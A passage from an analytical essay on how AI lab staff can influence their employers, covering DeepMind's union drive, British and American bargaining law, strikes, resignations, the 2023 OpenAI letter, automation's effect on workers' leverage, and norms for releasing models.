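Compulsory bargaining in Britain is also narrow in subject, covering only pay, hours and holidays. When Google refused recognition in May, it described the unions' request as covering those three subjects, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported an understanding that business strategy and corporate governance were out of scope. According to Steinhorn's sources, DeepMind first told staff that unions were undemocratic. It now argues that a union could not negotiate over which contracts or technologies staff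 work on.

This is right about what the law can force Google to do. The unions could win the ballot and Google could still refuse to discuss its work for the Pentagon. That is awkward for a campaign whose organisers told colleagues in November that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". People who joined to stop military work may find that the first meetings deal with matters such as annual leave instead.

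The two sides can still bargain over any other matters they agree on, according to the committee's guide, and the 1992 act behind the procedure lists the allocation of work and discipline among the proper subjects of a collective agreement. A conscience clause, which would write a right to refuse into the agreement, concerns both. Google could refuse to negotiate one, but it would have trouble arguing that such a clause was outside a union's remit.

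### Trading pay for a right to refuse

A union with the right to bargain over pay can accept a smaller rise in exchange for a conscience clause. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 1,200 staff earn an average of £150,000 each, for a total pay bill of £180 million. The union would settle for a 4% rise, or for 3.5% with a conscience clause. The smaller rise saves the company £900,000 a year. If 20 people a year use the clause and each loses a month's work while moving to another project, the company loses £250,000. Its net saving is £650,000 a year, and each employee gives up an average of £750 a year for the right to refuse.

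The same method would not get the company to give up a large contract. Even if staff gave up the whole 4% rise, the company would save only £7.2 million, whereas Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Pay bargaining is therefore much better suited to winning a right to refuse than to ending military work.

DeepMind's organisers want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance, but most general-purpose models could do either. An engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning may be improving a product for both hospitals and an army. A clause that covered only named military projects would be easy to apply but would not cover this engineer's work, while one that covered all improvements to Gemini would let much of the office refuse its main job. The two sides would also have to settle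 how quickly a manager must find other work for someone who objects, and who decides disputed cases.

A company and a union can also make a wider voluntary agreement. If they do so after the formal request, the company can't end the agreement for three years. At the video game company Rockstar Games, recognition would have covered pay, overtime, bonuses, leave and pensions, and given staff a right to be consulted on the introduction of AI and on layoffs, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). These terms go well beyond the legal minimum, although the right to be consulted would not have let staff veto the company's decisions.

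Unions have so far bargained mostly over how AI affects their own members. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, for instance, stops Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI tools. DeepMind's staff want to protect people outside the company, who take no part in the negotiations and whose interests are harder to write into an employment contract.

### Wider subjects and fewer people in the United States

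American staff would follow a different procedure under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. If 30% of a proposed bargaining unit sign cards, the union can ask the National Labor Relations Board for an election, which it wins with a majority of the votes cast. The employer must then bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment".

This also seems to exclude contracts with armies, but the limits are less strict than they appear. In *Ford Motor Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that working conditions included the price of food in a factory canteen. Two years later, in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB*, it held that a company did not have to bargain over a decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons, but still had to bargain over the effects on its staff.

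A decision to sell AI to the Pentagon looks more like closing part of a business for economic reasons, which US employers needn't bargain over, than setting canteen prices, which they must. But a union could argue that the company has to negotiate over the decision's effects on staff, including whether it may discipline an engineer for refusing military work and where that engineer goes next. The two sides may also discuss any other lawful subject, including the Pentagon contract itself, though the union can't hold up an agreement by insisting on it. The argument for compulsory bargaining over a conscience clause is therefore stronger in the United States than in Britain. It rests on analogy, however, and a company with good lawyers could contest it for years.

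The American act is stricter about who can take part. It excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or direct other staff, or who can effectively recommend such decisions. Supervisor status depends on authority rather than job title, so a research lead who hands out tasks and has a real say in hiring may well be a supervisor.

Barring managers from the bargaining unit is a serious handicap at an AI lab, because it can shut out the senior people with the most bargaining power. Jeff Dean, for example, could sign a court brief but could not have belonged to a bargaining unit. The British procedure has no such bar, though unions there often choose to leave managers out, as the CWU did at the Apple shop.

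### A union without recognition

Staff can also form a union and act together without seeking formal recognition. Google employees and contractors did this in January 2021, when they founded the Alphabet Workers Union as part of the Communications Workers of America. This followed a series of disputes with management, including over Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

The union did not have to win an election or argue about who belonged in a bargaining unit, so it could admit contractors as well as Google's own engineers. It can publicise grievances, organise petitions and advise members who get into trouble. But Google has no duty to negotiate with it as the representative of the company's whole staff.

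Small groups within such a union can still win recognition. In March 2022, retail workers for Google Fiber in Kansas City voted in an official election to join the Alphabet Workers Union (Fortune, 2022). They were employed by a subcontractor, BDS Connected Solutions, so BDS was the natural party to bargain with, although Google's decisions as the client also affected their jobs. Data workers at AI contractors may similarly win the right to negotiate with a firm that can't change what the lab asks of it.

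A union without recognition suits a workforce in which supporters are a scattered minority. Unlike a petition, it gives them a permanent organisation, and it lets them recruit more supporters before they risk a vote. In Britain, a union whose application for recognition fails can't repeat it for three years, which is a good reason to wait until support is solid.

### Why well-paid staff organise

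Steinhorn cites official American figures showing that 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with 10% of all workers. High salaries and shares in the company give tech staff less reason to join. Those who are unhappy can also usually find another job.

Research by Tan, Luka and Mazo on American tech professionals links their union activity to earlier protests over the social effects of their employers' work. The DeepMind campaign fits this pattern. Its organisers first objected to a broken promise about weapons, tried petitions and staff meetings, and turned to a union when those failed. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff hoped to regain leverage through "a seat at the table", perhaps in the company's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board.

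But people who speak to reporters about a union are usually its most committed supporters, and their colleagues may have other reasons to join. Steinhorn also attributes new interest in unions at Meta, Google and Microsoft partly to layoffs, job insecurity and growing surveillance of staff. One DeepMind employee told her that American staff worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and that some people at Anthropic were interested in organising because they feared a concentration of power.

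These motives can conflict. A researcher who wants Google to leave the arms business and a colleague who wants protection from layoffs may both vote for a union, then disagree about what to give up in the first negotiation. A union that talks only about Gaza and the Pentagon may put off people who would have joined to protect their jobs, but it may lose the members who started it if it talks only about pay.

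### The vote at Rockstar Games

In November 2026, British staff at Rockstar, which makes the *Grand Theft Auto* games, voted against recognition of the Independent Workers Union of Great Britain (IWGB) at the company's five British offices. They are skilled tech workers, though they don't build frontier models. The vote was 1,163 against and 381 in favour, or 75.3% to 24.7%, on a turnout of just over 93%, according to Engadget's *Workers at GTA 6 studio Rockstar Games vote overwhelmingly against union recognition*.

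It is unclear why so many voted no. The two-week ballot opened on 12 November, just before the release of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which earned $3.79 billion from pre-orders and first-day sales. Staff may have felt loyal to a company enjoying such success. Rockstar had also been less hostile to a vote than many employers. Pooran reports in *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal* that the company agreed to the ballot after four months of meetings with the union, and its head of publishing had told Bloomberg that if staff wanted a union, "they will have a union". Some staff may also have been afraid, since Rockstar had dismissed 31 IWGB members a year earlier, though the company denies that union activity was the reason.

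The union's members can keep organising, and the IWGB says the campaign got people who knew nothing about unions to discuss their contracts for the first time, according to GamesRadar+'s *Following GTA 6 release, Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*. But management has no obligation to meet them regularly.

The result shows why DeepMind's organisers should not rely on the 98% vote among their own members, and how much turnout can matter. At Rockstar, 381 of about 1,657 eligible voters, or 23%, voted in favour. Those 381 votes would have won if total turnout had been below 46%. DeepMind's organisers could likewise win with the votes of a quarter of the unit if fewer than half of its members voted. If 93% vote, as at Rockstar, they will need 559 votes in a unit of 1,200.

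## Strikes, boycotts and resignations

Managers take a union's demands more seriously if they think its members might stop work. Staff without a union can stop too, and outside academics can refuse to collaborate. These methods differ in leverage, meaning how much withholding work harms the company compared with the people who withhold it. It also matters whether people can return to work afterwards, because those who still have their jobs can act again.

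Suppose that 25 of the 50 engineers in the earlier examples act together, and that improving the company's main model takes up 60% of their time. The range for resignation comes from the earlier table on hiring.

| Action | Person-months of work lost | What each person risks | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a task that takes a tenth of their time, for three months | 0 to 7.5 | A reprimand or a missed promotion | Yes |
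| Walk out for a day | About 1 | A day's pay | It ends by itself |
| Stop research for three months | 45 | Lost pay, perhaps dismissal | Yes, but the delay remains |
| Resign | 75 to 210 | Salary and unvested shares | Rarely |
| Boycott by outside academics | None directly | Joint papers and grants | Yes |

A three-month research strike does 60% as much damage as a mass resignation if the company can fill every post in that time. Resigning does far more damage if the company struggles to hire, but, unlike a strike, it can't be repeated.

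### Stopping research but not maintenance

In May 2026, Google DeepMind staff around the world were considering "research strikes". According to Computer Weekly, they would abstain from work expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, but continue the rest of their work. Nolan reports that the CWU described research strikes as part of the campaign against military contracts. None seems to have taken place by early December.

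The strikers would first have to agree on which work to stop. An engineer could keep fixing security holes and stop training larger models, but a lot of work falls in between. Safety research is an awkward case because, if a company is waiting for safety tests before it releases a model, strikers who do only safety work may bring the release forward. A written list of suspended projects would help, as would a statement of what would end the strike. Without these, managers may just see a group of people who have become less productive.

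A research strike also takes a long time to hurt the company. Gemini would keep running, and customers would notice nothing until the next model was late or disappointing. Strikers might have to hold out for months on reduced pay, and in the United States the company might permanently replace them. But a delay of a few months can hurt a lab in a close race, and hospitals and other customers would keep the services they depend on.

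Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October, described a more disruptive strike to Steinhorn. She said that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT "need continuous maintenance" and that their makers could not withstand strikes. Belfield had made a similar argument in 2020. A car maker can sell finished cars during a strike, but a tech company can't stockpile its services. He also thought that AI organisations could not keep going with only a few staff. This applies more to research than to running an existing model, which a few managers could probably keep online for a while. Liguori added that she was not saying a strike was close.

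### A strike of one

Liguori had already tried stopping work on her own. According to HR NEWS, she learned about Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government, when Google fired staff who had protested against it in 2024. Breese (2026) reports in *'Nice face of the devil'* that Liguori wrote to her immediate colleagues urging them to act after she returned from maternity leave in August 2025. She also joined the union drive and helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026. The day after Google announced its classified contract in April, she began what Biddle calls a "personal sick-out", combining sick leave and holiday to stop working.

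This did Google very little harm. Liguori's project was to route electricity through power grids more efficiently, work she came to call "building the nice face of the devil". Her absence delayed something the Pentagon did not need. Employers also plan for sick leave and holiday, so taking them as a form of stoppage doesn't force managers to respond to any demand. People who strongly object to a contract often work on unrelated projects, which limits the labour they can withhold from it.

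She later concluded that petitions had not been enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said. A strike would certainly have been harder to ignore, but probably too few people would have joined one in April. If everyone in Google's AI division known to have signed the letter against classified work had gone on strike, DeepMind would have lost roughly 2% of its staff's work. The strike could have disrupted more if many of them trained Gemini, but nobody has published a breakdown of the signatories by team. Liguori and her colleagues would probably have needed to build the union first.

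### The Google walkout of 2018

On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. A week earlier, the New York Times had reported that Google gave a departing executive $90 million after finding an allegation of sexual misconduct against him credible. He denied the allegation.

Even if all 20,000 protesters had stopped for a full day, Google would have lost only about 0.1% of a year's work. But newspapers around the world printed photographs of the crowds, and staff could see how many colleagues were angry. A week later Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration instead of court, and in 2019 it stopped requiring arbitration for other disputes too. Belfield says the walkout contributed to the change. It applied to full-time workers, and contractors, who had also walked out, gained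 much less. The organisers also asked for an employee representative on the board and did not get one.

Ending forced arbitration was a fairly easy concession for Google because it lost the company no customers and gave its rivals no advantage. A company that turns down a military contract loses the revenue and may anger the government, so a walkout of the same size might achieve much less against the Pentagon deal.

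The organisers risked more than the few hours' pay that most protesters stood to lose. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research project, said the company told her that her role would be "changed dramatically" and that to stay she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics and her position at the AI Now Institute, a research centre she had co-founded. She and another organiser, Claire Stapleton, left in 2019. Google denied retaliating against them.

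### Two academic boycotts

In April 2018, about 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university. A new centre there was working with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and the researchers feared that it would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST's president quickly replied that the university had no such plans, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

A group of 50 could succeed because universities depend heavily on outsiders for joint research, visits and prestige. According to Belfield, the boycott covered every part of KAIST, so even a biologist with no connection to the centre had a reason to want it settled. The demand was also easy to meet, because KAIST did not have to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha. If the university had never planned to build such weapons, the boycott changed only what it said in public. A similar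 boycott would put less pressure on a frontier lab, which can hire the academics it needs and often supplies others with computing power.

American physicists had organised a much larger boycott in 1985. Groups at Cornell and the University of Illinois asked colleagues to pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. By May 1986, about 3,700 professors and senior researchers had signed, along with 2,800 graduate students and junior researchers. The signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

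The pledge did not leave the programme short of scientists. Its managers said they had received far more proposals from universities than they could fund, and most of the money went to companies and government laboratories anyway. Many signers gave up little, because they worked in fields that the programme would not have funded. In Belfield's terms, the signers were more effective as trusted experts than as scarce labour. Most of the professors in the best departments refused the money, which made it harder for the government to present university research as an endorsement of the plan.

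Congress gave the programme about a third less for 1987 than Reagan had requested. But Congress had also cut his request the year before, and many members were worried about the budget deficit and arms control. The pledge probably strengthened the case for cuts without being the main reason for them. The programme continued until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and gave it narrower aims.

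### OpenAI, November 2023

No other action by AI workers has achieved so much so quickly as OpenAI staff's threat to leave the company. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. On Monday, staff published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

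Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee and said it would match their pay, so an employee deciding whether to sign had little need to be sure that others would sign too.

Staff also stood to lose money if they did nothing. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and investors would have paid much less for a company that had lost Altman and its best researchers. Press reports put the planned sale at around $1 billion, an average of $1.3 million for each of 770 employees. Some people surely signed out of loyalty or because they thought the board had behaved badly, but in this case acting on principle was also in their financial interest.

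The board had very little leverage because it could not run OpenAI without its staff, and Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, was offering to hire them all. Senior executives signed the letter, as did Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Signing was therefore safe, and may have been more comfortable than refusing. Business Insider later reported that many employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft. But the directors could not count on employees refusing to go, and the threat succeeded without anyone having to move to Microsoft.

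The staff clearly succeeded, but the public may not have benefited. OpenAI's board existed to hold the company to its charitable mission. Whether or not the directors had good reasons for dismissing Altman, the employees used their leverage to remove a check on management.

### Could staff do the same against management?

Most of these conditions would be missing if staff opposed their own executives. Managers would not organise the signatures, and people would be afraid to sign. Rivals would gladly hire the best researchers but would have no reason to take everyone. Opponents of military work would have few places to go apart from Anthropic.

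Employees who own shares would usually have a financial reason to side with management, too. OpenAI employees protected the value of their shares by threatening to leave, but Google staff might reduce the value of theirs by forcing the company to give up a large contract.

When DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, its founders secured a promise that militaries would never use its technology and that an independent board would oversee any artificial general intelligence it built. According to Lovely, that board met once, in 2015. Two years later the founders, worried about what Google would do with their inventions, tried to break away. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. As at OpenAI, DeepMind's leaders and staff could have left together, but Google could afford to make staying more attractive.

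A mass resignation threat like the one at OpenAI in 2023 is most likely to recur when a lab's leaders disagree. If a respected research chief left over a broken promise and had investors ready to pay for a new lab, that lab could offer jobs to the staff left behind, as Microsoft did in 2023. Staff without such an ally would need a substitute, such as a fund to pay them while they looked for work. A fund could replace a few months' salary, but hardly the shares that many researchers would give up.

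### Why a threat can be worth more than a resignation

In 2019, Demis Hassabis said that the best thing AI researchers could do was to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with (quoted in Belfield). Several Google employees followed this advice in 2026 and resigned. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) names three of them: Liguori, the DeepMind scientist Andreas Kirsch and the security director René Mayrhofer. Alex Turner had also left in June. "Exodus" is a strong word for a few people at a company of Google's size, and Google kept its military contracts.

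A threat to resign gives the company a reason to make concessions. Once the person has left, the company gains nothing by giving in unless it expects others to follow. A threat can be repeated, although managers will believe it less each time the person stays anyway. People who plan to leave can keep some leverage by giving notice early and naming a condition on which they would stay.

Resignations can also make it harder for the remaining staff to act together. Suppose that 26 of the 50 engineers would join a refusal that needs 25. If two of them resign first and their replacements have no objection to the project, only 24 remain and the refusal fails. After a public row, people with doubts are less likely to apply for the vacancies, so the replacements may well be less concerned than those who left.

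### What a resignation tells other people

The case for quitting is that people believe someone who gives up something valuable. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a project is seriously dangerous. Staff would probably write a critical letter if it were dangerous, but they might also write one if it were not. A senior engineer would rarely quit in either case, but would be ten times as likely to quit if the danger were real. A resignation should therefore raise the official's estimate to about 70%, and a letter should raise it by less.

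| What the official sees | Chance of seeing it if the project is dangerous | Chance if it is not | Official's new estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critical letter | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| A senior engineer resigns in protest | 30% | 3% | 71% |

These figures are invented, and real resignations are harder to interpret. An engineer with several million dollars and offers from three rivals gives up much less by resigning than one with a mortgage and a work visa. When leaving is easy, a threat to leave is more credible, as at OpenAI, but an actual resignation is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

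Leaving can also free people to speak. Liguori's contract, like those of other DeepMind staff in Britain, contained a non-disparagement clause that barred her for life from criticising the company. She spoke to the BBC anyway on 21 October, and Kirsch posted the clause online the same day. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Kirsch had raised the clause through a formal disclosure in September and that nothing had changed. On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also removed the lifetime ban from new hires' contracts, and by December, according to Steinhorn, it was considering changing existing ones.

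In nine days, two people who had resigned won a concession that an internal complaint had not. Google gave up little, because the courts might not have enforced the clause it dropped. It did not change the military contracts that had led the two to resign.

A departing colleague can also recruit others. HR NEWS reports that Liguori considered not returning from maternity leave until she spoke to someone who was leaving DeepMind for ethical reasons. That person put her in touch with the union organisers, and she stayed for another year to help them. A resignation therefore helps those who remain most if the person leaving first passes on contacts and unfinished work. The union lost an active member when Liguori left, but employees told Steinhorn that the publicity may have made management more cautious with the organisers.

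### Has this leverage peaked?

Lovely's warning about automation applies to all these methods, because they depend on the employer needing people. In May 2026, when he thought AI researchers' power was near its peak, he told them, "Should you succeed, your leverage goes away first, then ours."

Figures from Anthropic seem to support this. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to an October securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that although AI wrote most of its production code too, about 88% of code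 changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Anthropic's 90% and DeepMind's 88% could both be true of the same company, because Anthropic's figure measures who writes the code and DeepMind's measures whether a person has to be involved. DeepMind's measure matters much more for a strike. If Claude writes nearly all the code but an engineer has to direct and check each change, the work still stops when the engineers strike.

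The table shows how much work would continue during a strike if DeepMind could complete the other 12% of its changes without people, and Anthropic could do the same with the 26% of work that Claude led. The second assumption understates the strikers' leverage, since people supervised that work. In the last column, each person still at work oversees 50% more than usual.

| Work that needs no human | Everyone strikes | Half strike | Half strike, the rest oversee more |
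|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (DeepMind) | 12% | 56% | 78% |
| 26% (Anthropic) | 26% | 63% | 82% |
| 60% (a possible future) | 60% | 80% | 90% |

A strike by everyone would still be devastating at either company. A strike by half the staff would be much less effective if the others could take on more work, which AI tools may make easier. How quickly one engineer can take over another's supervision of AI tools should therefore matter more to organisers than how many lines of code Claude writes.

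Automation can increase workers' leverage before removing it. As long as every change needs a person, an engineer who oversees ten AI agents holds up more work by stopping than one who writes code alone. That leverage disappears when the agents can work without that engineer, or when a colleague can oversee twenty. Leverage may also peak at different times for different people. Google staff as a whole may already be past their peak, judging by what they told Nolan. But DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, and its human resources team worries about people leaving. Her sources thought that models were changing too fast for the company to train replacements. These sources support the union, so they have reason to stress how much the company needs them. Rapid change also makes existing staff's knowledge outdated.

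Lovely's claim is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish a date. DeepMind's figures suggest that a well-supported strike would still hurt in late 2026. That could change within months, since the share of work led by Claude at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in half a year. A union at DeepMind that won recognition in early 2027 might therefore have little time to use its leverage.

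A strike could also make AI development less safe. If the people who check AI agents' work went on strike, managers under pressure might let the agents run with less supervision. Strikers could exempt safety monitoring and review, as hospital staff often maintain emergency care during strikes. But as AI takes over other tasks, checking may be most of the work that still needs people, so a strike that exempted it would give workers little leverage.

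## Agreeing on when to release a model

A strike can delay one company's model, but another developer can still release something similar. When the danger is that people might misuse a model, every developer able to build a similar one has to hold back. Researchers and companies have therefore tried to agree on release norms, which are shared but not legally binding rules on when and how to make a model available.

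### One optimist is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why good intentions aren't enough to prevent harmful releases. Suppose several developers could each release the same kind of model, and each honestly estimates whether that would do more good than harm. If release would be harmful, most of them may realise it and hold back, but the model still comes out if just one is too optimistic. This is the unilateralist's curse, which resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

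If each of n developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful release to be safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that they all get it right. With ten developers and a 5% chance of error each, all ten hold back about 60% of the time, so a harmful model comes out about 40% of the time. A single developer would have released it only 5% of the time.

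The chance of error depends on how harmful the release would be. In the paper's model, each developer's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each developer has a 16% chance of thinking the release worthwhile. With four developers, the chance of a harmful release is about 50%.

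Developers can correct for this, even if they can't talk to one another, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Under similar assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two developers should release only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and each of four only if they estimate it at 1 or more. A lab that thinks a release is safe should ask why others with similar models have held back.

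### Votes, vetoes and shared mistakes

Developers who can talk to one another could vote. If six of the ten had to agree before anyone released a model, the chance of a harmful release would fall to about 3 in a million. Requiring all ten to agree would lower it further, but would give each developer a veto over useful releases. In the table, each developer is also assumed to have a 5% chance of mistaking a useful model for a harmful one.

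| Rule | Harmful model comes out | Useful model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 40% | Almost never |
| Six of ten must agree | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| All ten must agree | Almost never | 40% |

These figures assume that developers make mistakes independently, which is unrealistic because they read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. Suppose that half of each developer's 5% chance of error comes from a flawed test that all ten use. Whenever that test misses a danger, all ten vote for release, so a harmful model gets through about 2.5% of the time, roughly 9,000 times as often as before. If the developers act alone, the chance of a harmful release falls from 40% to about 25%, because more of their mistakes coincide. Voting is still about ten times safer than acting alone, but the developers would gain more from using different tests than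 from adding voters.

The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act would lean towards going ahead, because it would exclude any developers who had decided years ago that the technology was too dangerous to build. A vote among frontier labs would have this bias, and would also leave out nearly everyone who would live with the consequences.

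Some developers may refuse to be bound by any vote. If eight of the ten accept majority rule and two don't, the chance of a harmful release is about 10%, almost all of it from those two. A norm can therefore do a lot of good even if some developers don't join, unless those developers are the most reckless.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly support deference to the group. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than their failures, and that earlier generations may have been so deferential that a little more unilateral action did them good.

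The objection is strongest when secrecy protects the people keeping the secret, as it did in Ellsberg's case. It is weaker for a model that could help strangers attack a hospital's computers, particularly if the developer publishes the weights, which nobody can recall.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company initially withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, saying people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. It published a version less than a tenth of that size, then larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, an approach it called staged release. Between stages it looked for signs of misuse and worked with universities that studied how convincing the text was and how easily software could detect it.

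Other people could build the model too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had made his own version and would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published theirs on 22 August and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Even though Leahy held back, their full-size copy was available about eleven weeks before OpenAI's.

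OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and many researchers thought the original warnings exaggerated. Staged release still gave researchers nine months to study the model, and the delay did little harm. It also made gradual release a respectable choice for later developers. When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access through its own servers, where it could cut off abusive customers. That arrangement was also good for business, so it is hard to tell how much caution motivated the company.

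### Rules for papers, products and proteins

Other groups tried to change what researchers publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work. Reviewers could also refer papers to ethics advisers. According to the organisers, 13 of more than 9,000 submissions got a full ethics review, and the conference rejected four of those 13 on ethical grounds.

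For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements and found that they varied widely in how specific and how certain they sounded. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), who collected the statements from every accepted paper, concluded in *AI Ethics Statements* that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with checklist questions. The requirement got thousands of researchers to write about harm, many for the first time, but it applied too late in the process to affect most releases, because by the time authors submit a paper they have finished the work and have often posted it online.

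The Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profit groups, tried to address this timing problem in 2021. Its six recommendations included reviewing a project's risks early, praising researchers who point out possible harms, and considering those harms in peer review. The recommendations were voluntary, and it is hard to trace any particular decision to them.

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which sold access to language models, published joint practices for deploying them. They agreed to ban harmful uses, enforce the bans with filters and monitoring, and disclose weaknesses. They also called for decent conditions for people who review model outputs, including a right to opt out of a task. Much of this was what the companies already did. The practices also assumed that the developer controlled the model after release. The following month an international group of researchers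 published BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3. Anyone could download it, so the companies' monitoring methods did not work for it.

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of commitments, and the number of signatories later passed 170. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, which is open to interpretation. They also promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. This is easier to check, because a laboratory's invoices would show whether it had kept the promise. It also covers a step that every dangerous project has to go through, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. However, people who never signed can still order from suppliers that don't screen.

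### Who decided in 2026

In 2026 each frontier lab still decided for itself when to release a model, though increasingly under government pressure. In April, Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security holes. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the government put export controls on Mythos and Fable, a more restricted Anthropic model, for 18 days. The government's voluntary review gives officials 30 days with a new model before release.

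No industry body sets release dates. The Frontier Model Forum helps its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information about risks. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, nor is any start-up. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. He said they had not discussed how to counter it, for fear of breaking competition law.

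Distillation limits what one lab can achieve by delaying a model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that in mid-2026 open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, according to Just Security. Suppose a lab gives defenders a model four months before everyone else, and a downloadable copy appears five months after the general release. The defenders then have nine months to prepare instead of five. But if a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone one month after the defenders get access, distillers can copy that instead, and the first lab has lost four months of sales to give defenders six months instead of five.

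### The dispute over open weights

In the summer of 2026, the industry was divided over who should be able to download powerful models. On 24 July, Microsoft and its allies, including Nvidia and Amazon, published a letter defending open weights. According to Willison, they were trying to prevent government limits on open models. The signatories argued that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They said that if a few companies control the best models, each is a single point of failure and competition suffers, whereas open weights let many more people find flaws and build safeguards. They also defended distillation as a standard technique.

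Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it replied that it had never called for a ban on open weights but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Amodei warned that criminals could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States.

Supporters and opponents of open weights disagree mainly about whether outsiders do more good by inspecting a model than harm by misusing it. A company that runs a closed model can block suspicious requests and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Just Security points out that users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's training to refuse harmful requests. But outsiders can't examine a closed model nearly as closely, and have to take the company's word for much of what is inside it. The case for openness is strong for models of modest ability, because misuse would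 do limited damage. It weakens as models become capable enough to help with a serious attack, because a single mistaken release could then do great harm.

Both sides also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. An American rule would not have settled the matter. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. David Sacks made a related case against regulation in August, arguing that a testing agency would create "long queues" for approval and handicap American labs against Chinese ones that faced no such constraint (Fortune, 2026).

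### "We will if the others do"

A company that fears losing customers to a less careful rival can promise to hold back if its rivals do too. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the labs' safety promises, recommends this for measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one lab took them. The lab would commit to act if assured that all the other frontier labs would too, and would explain what assurance it needed.

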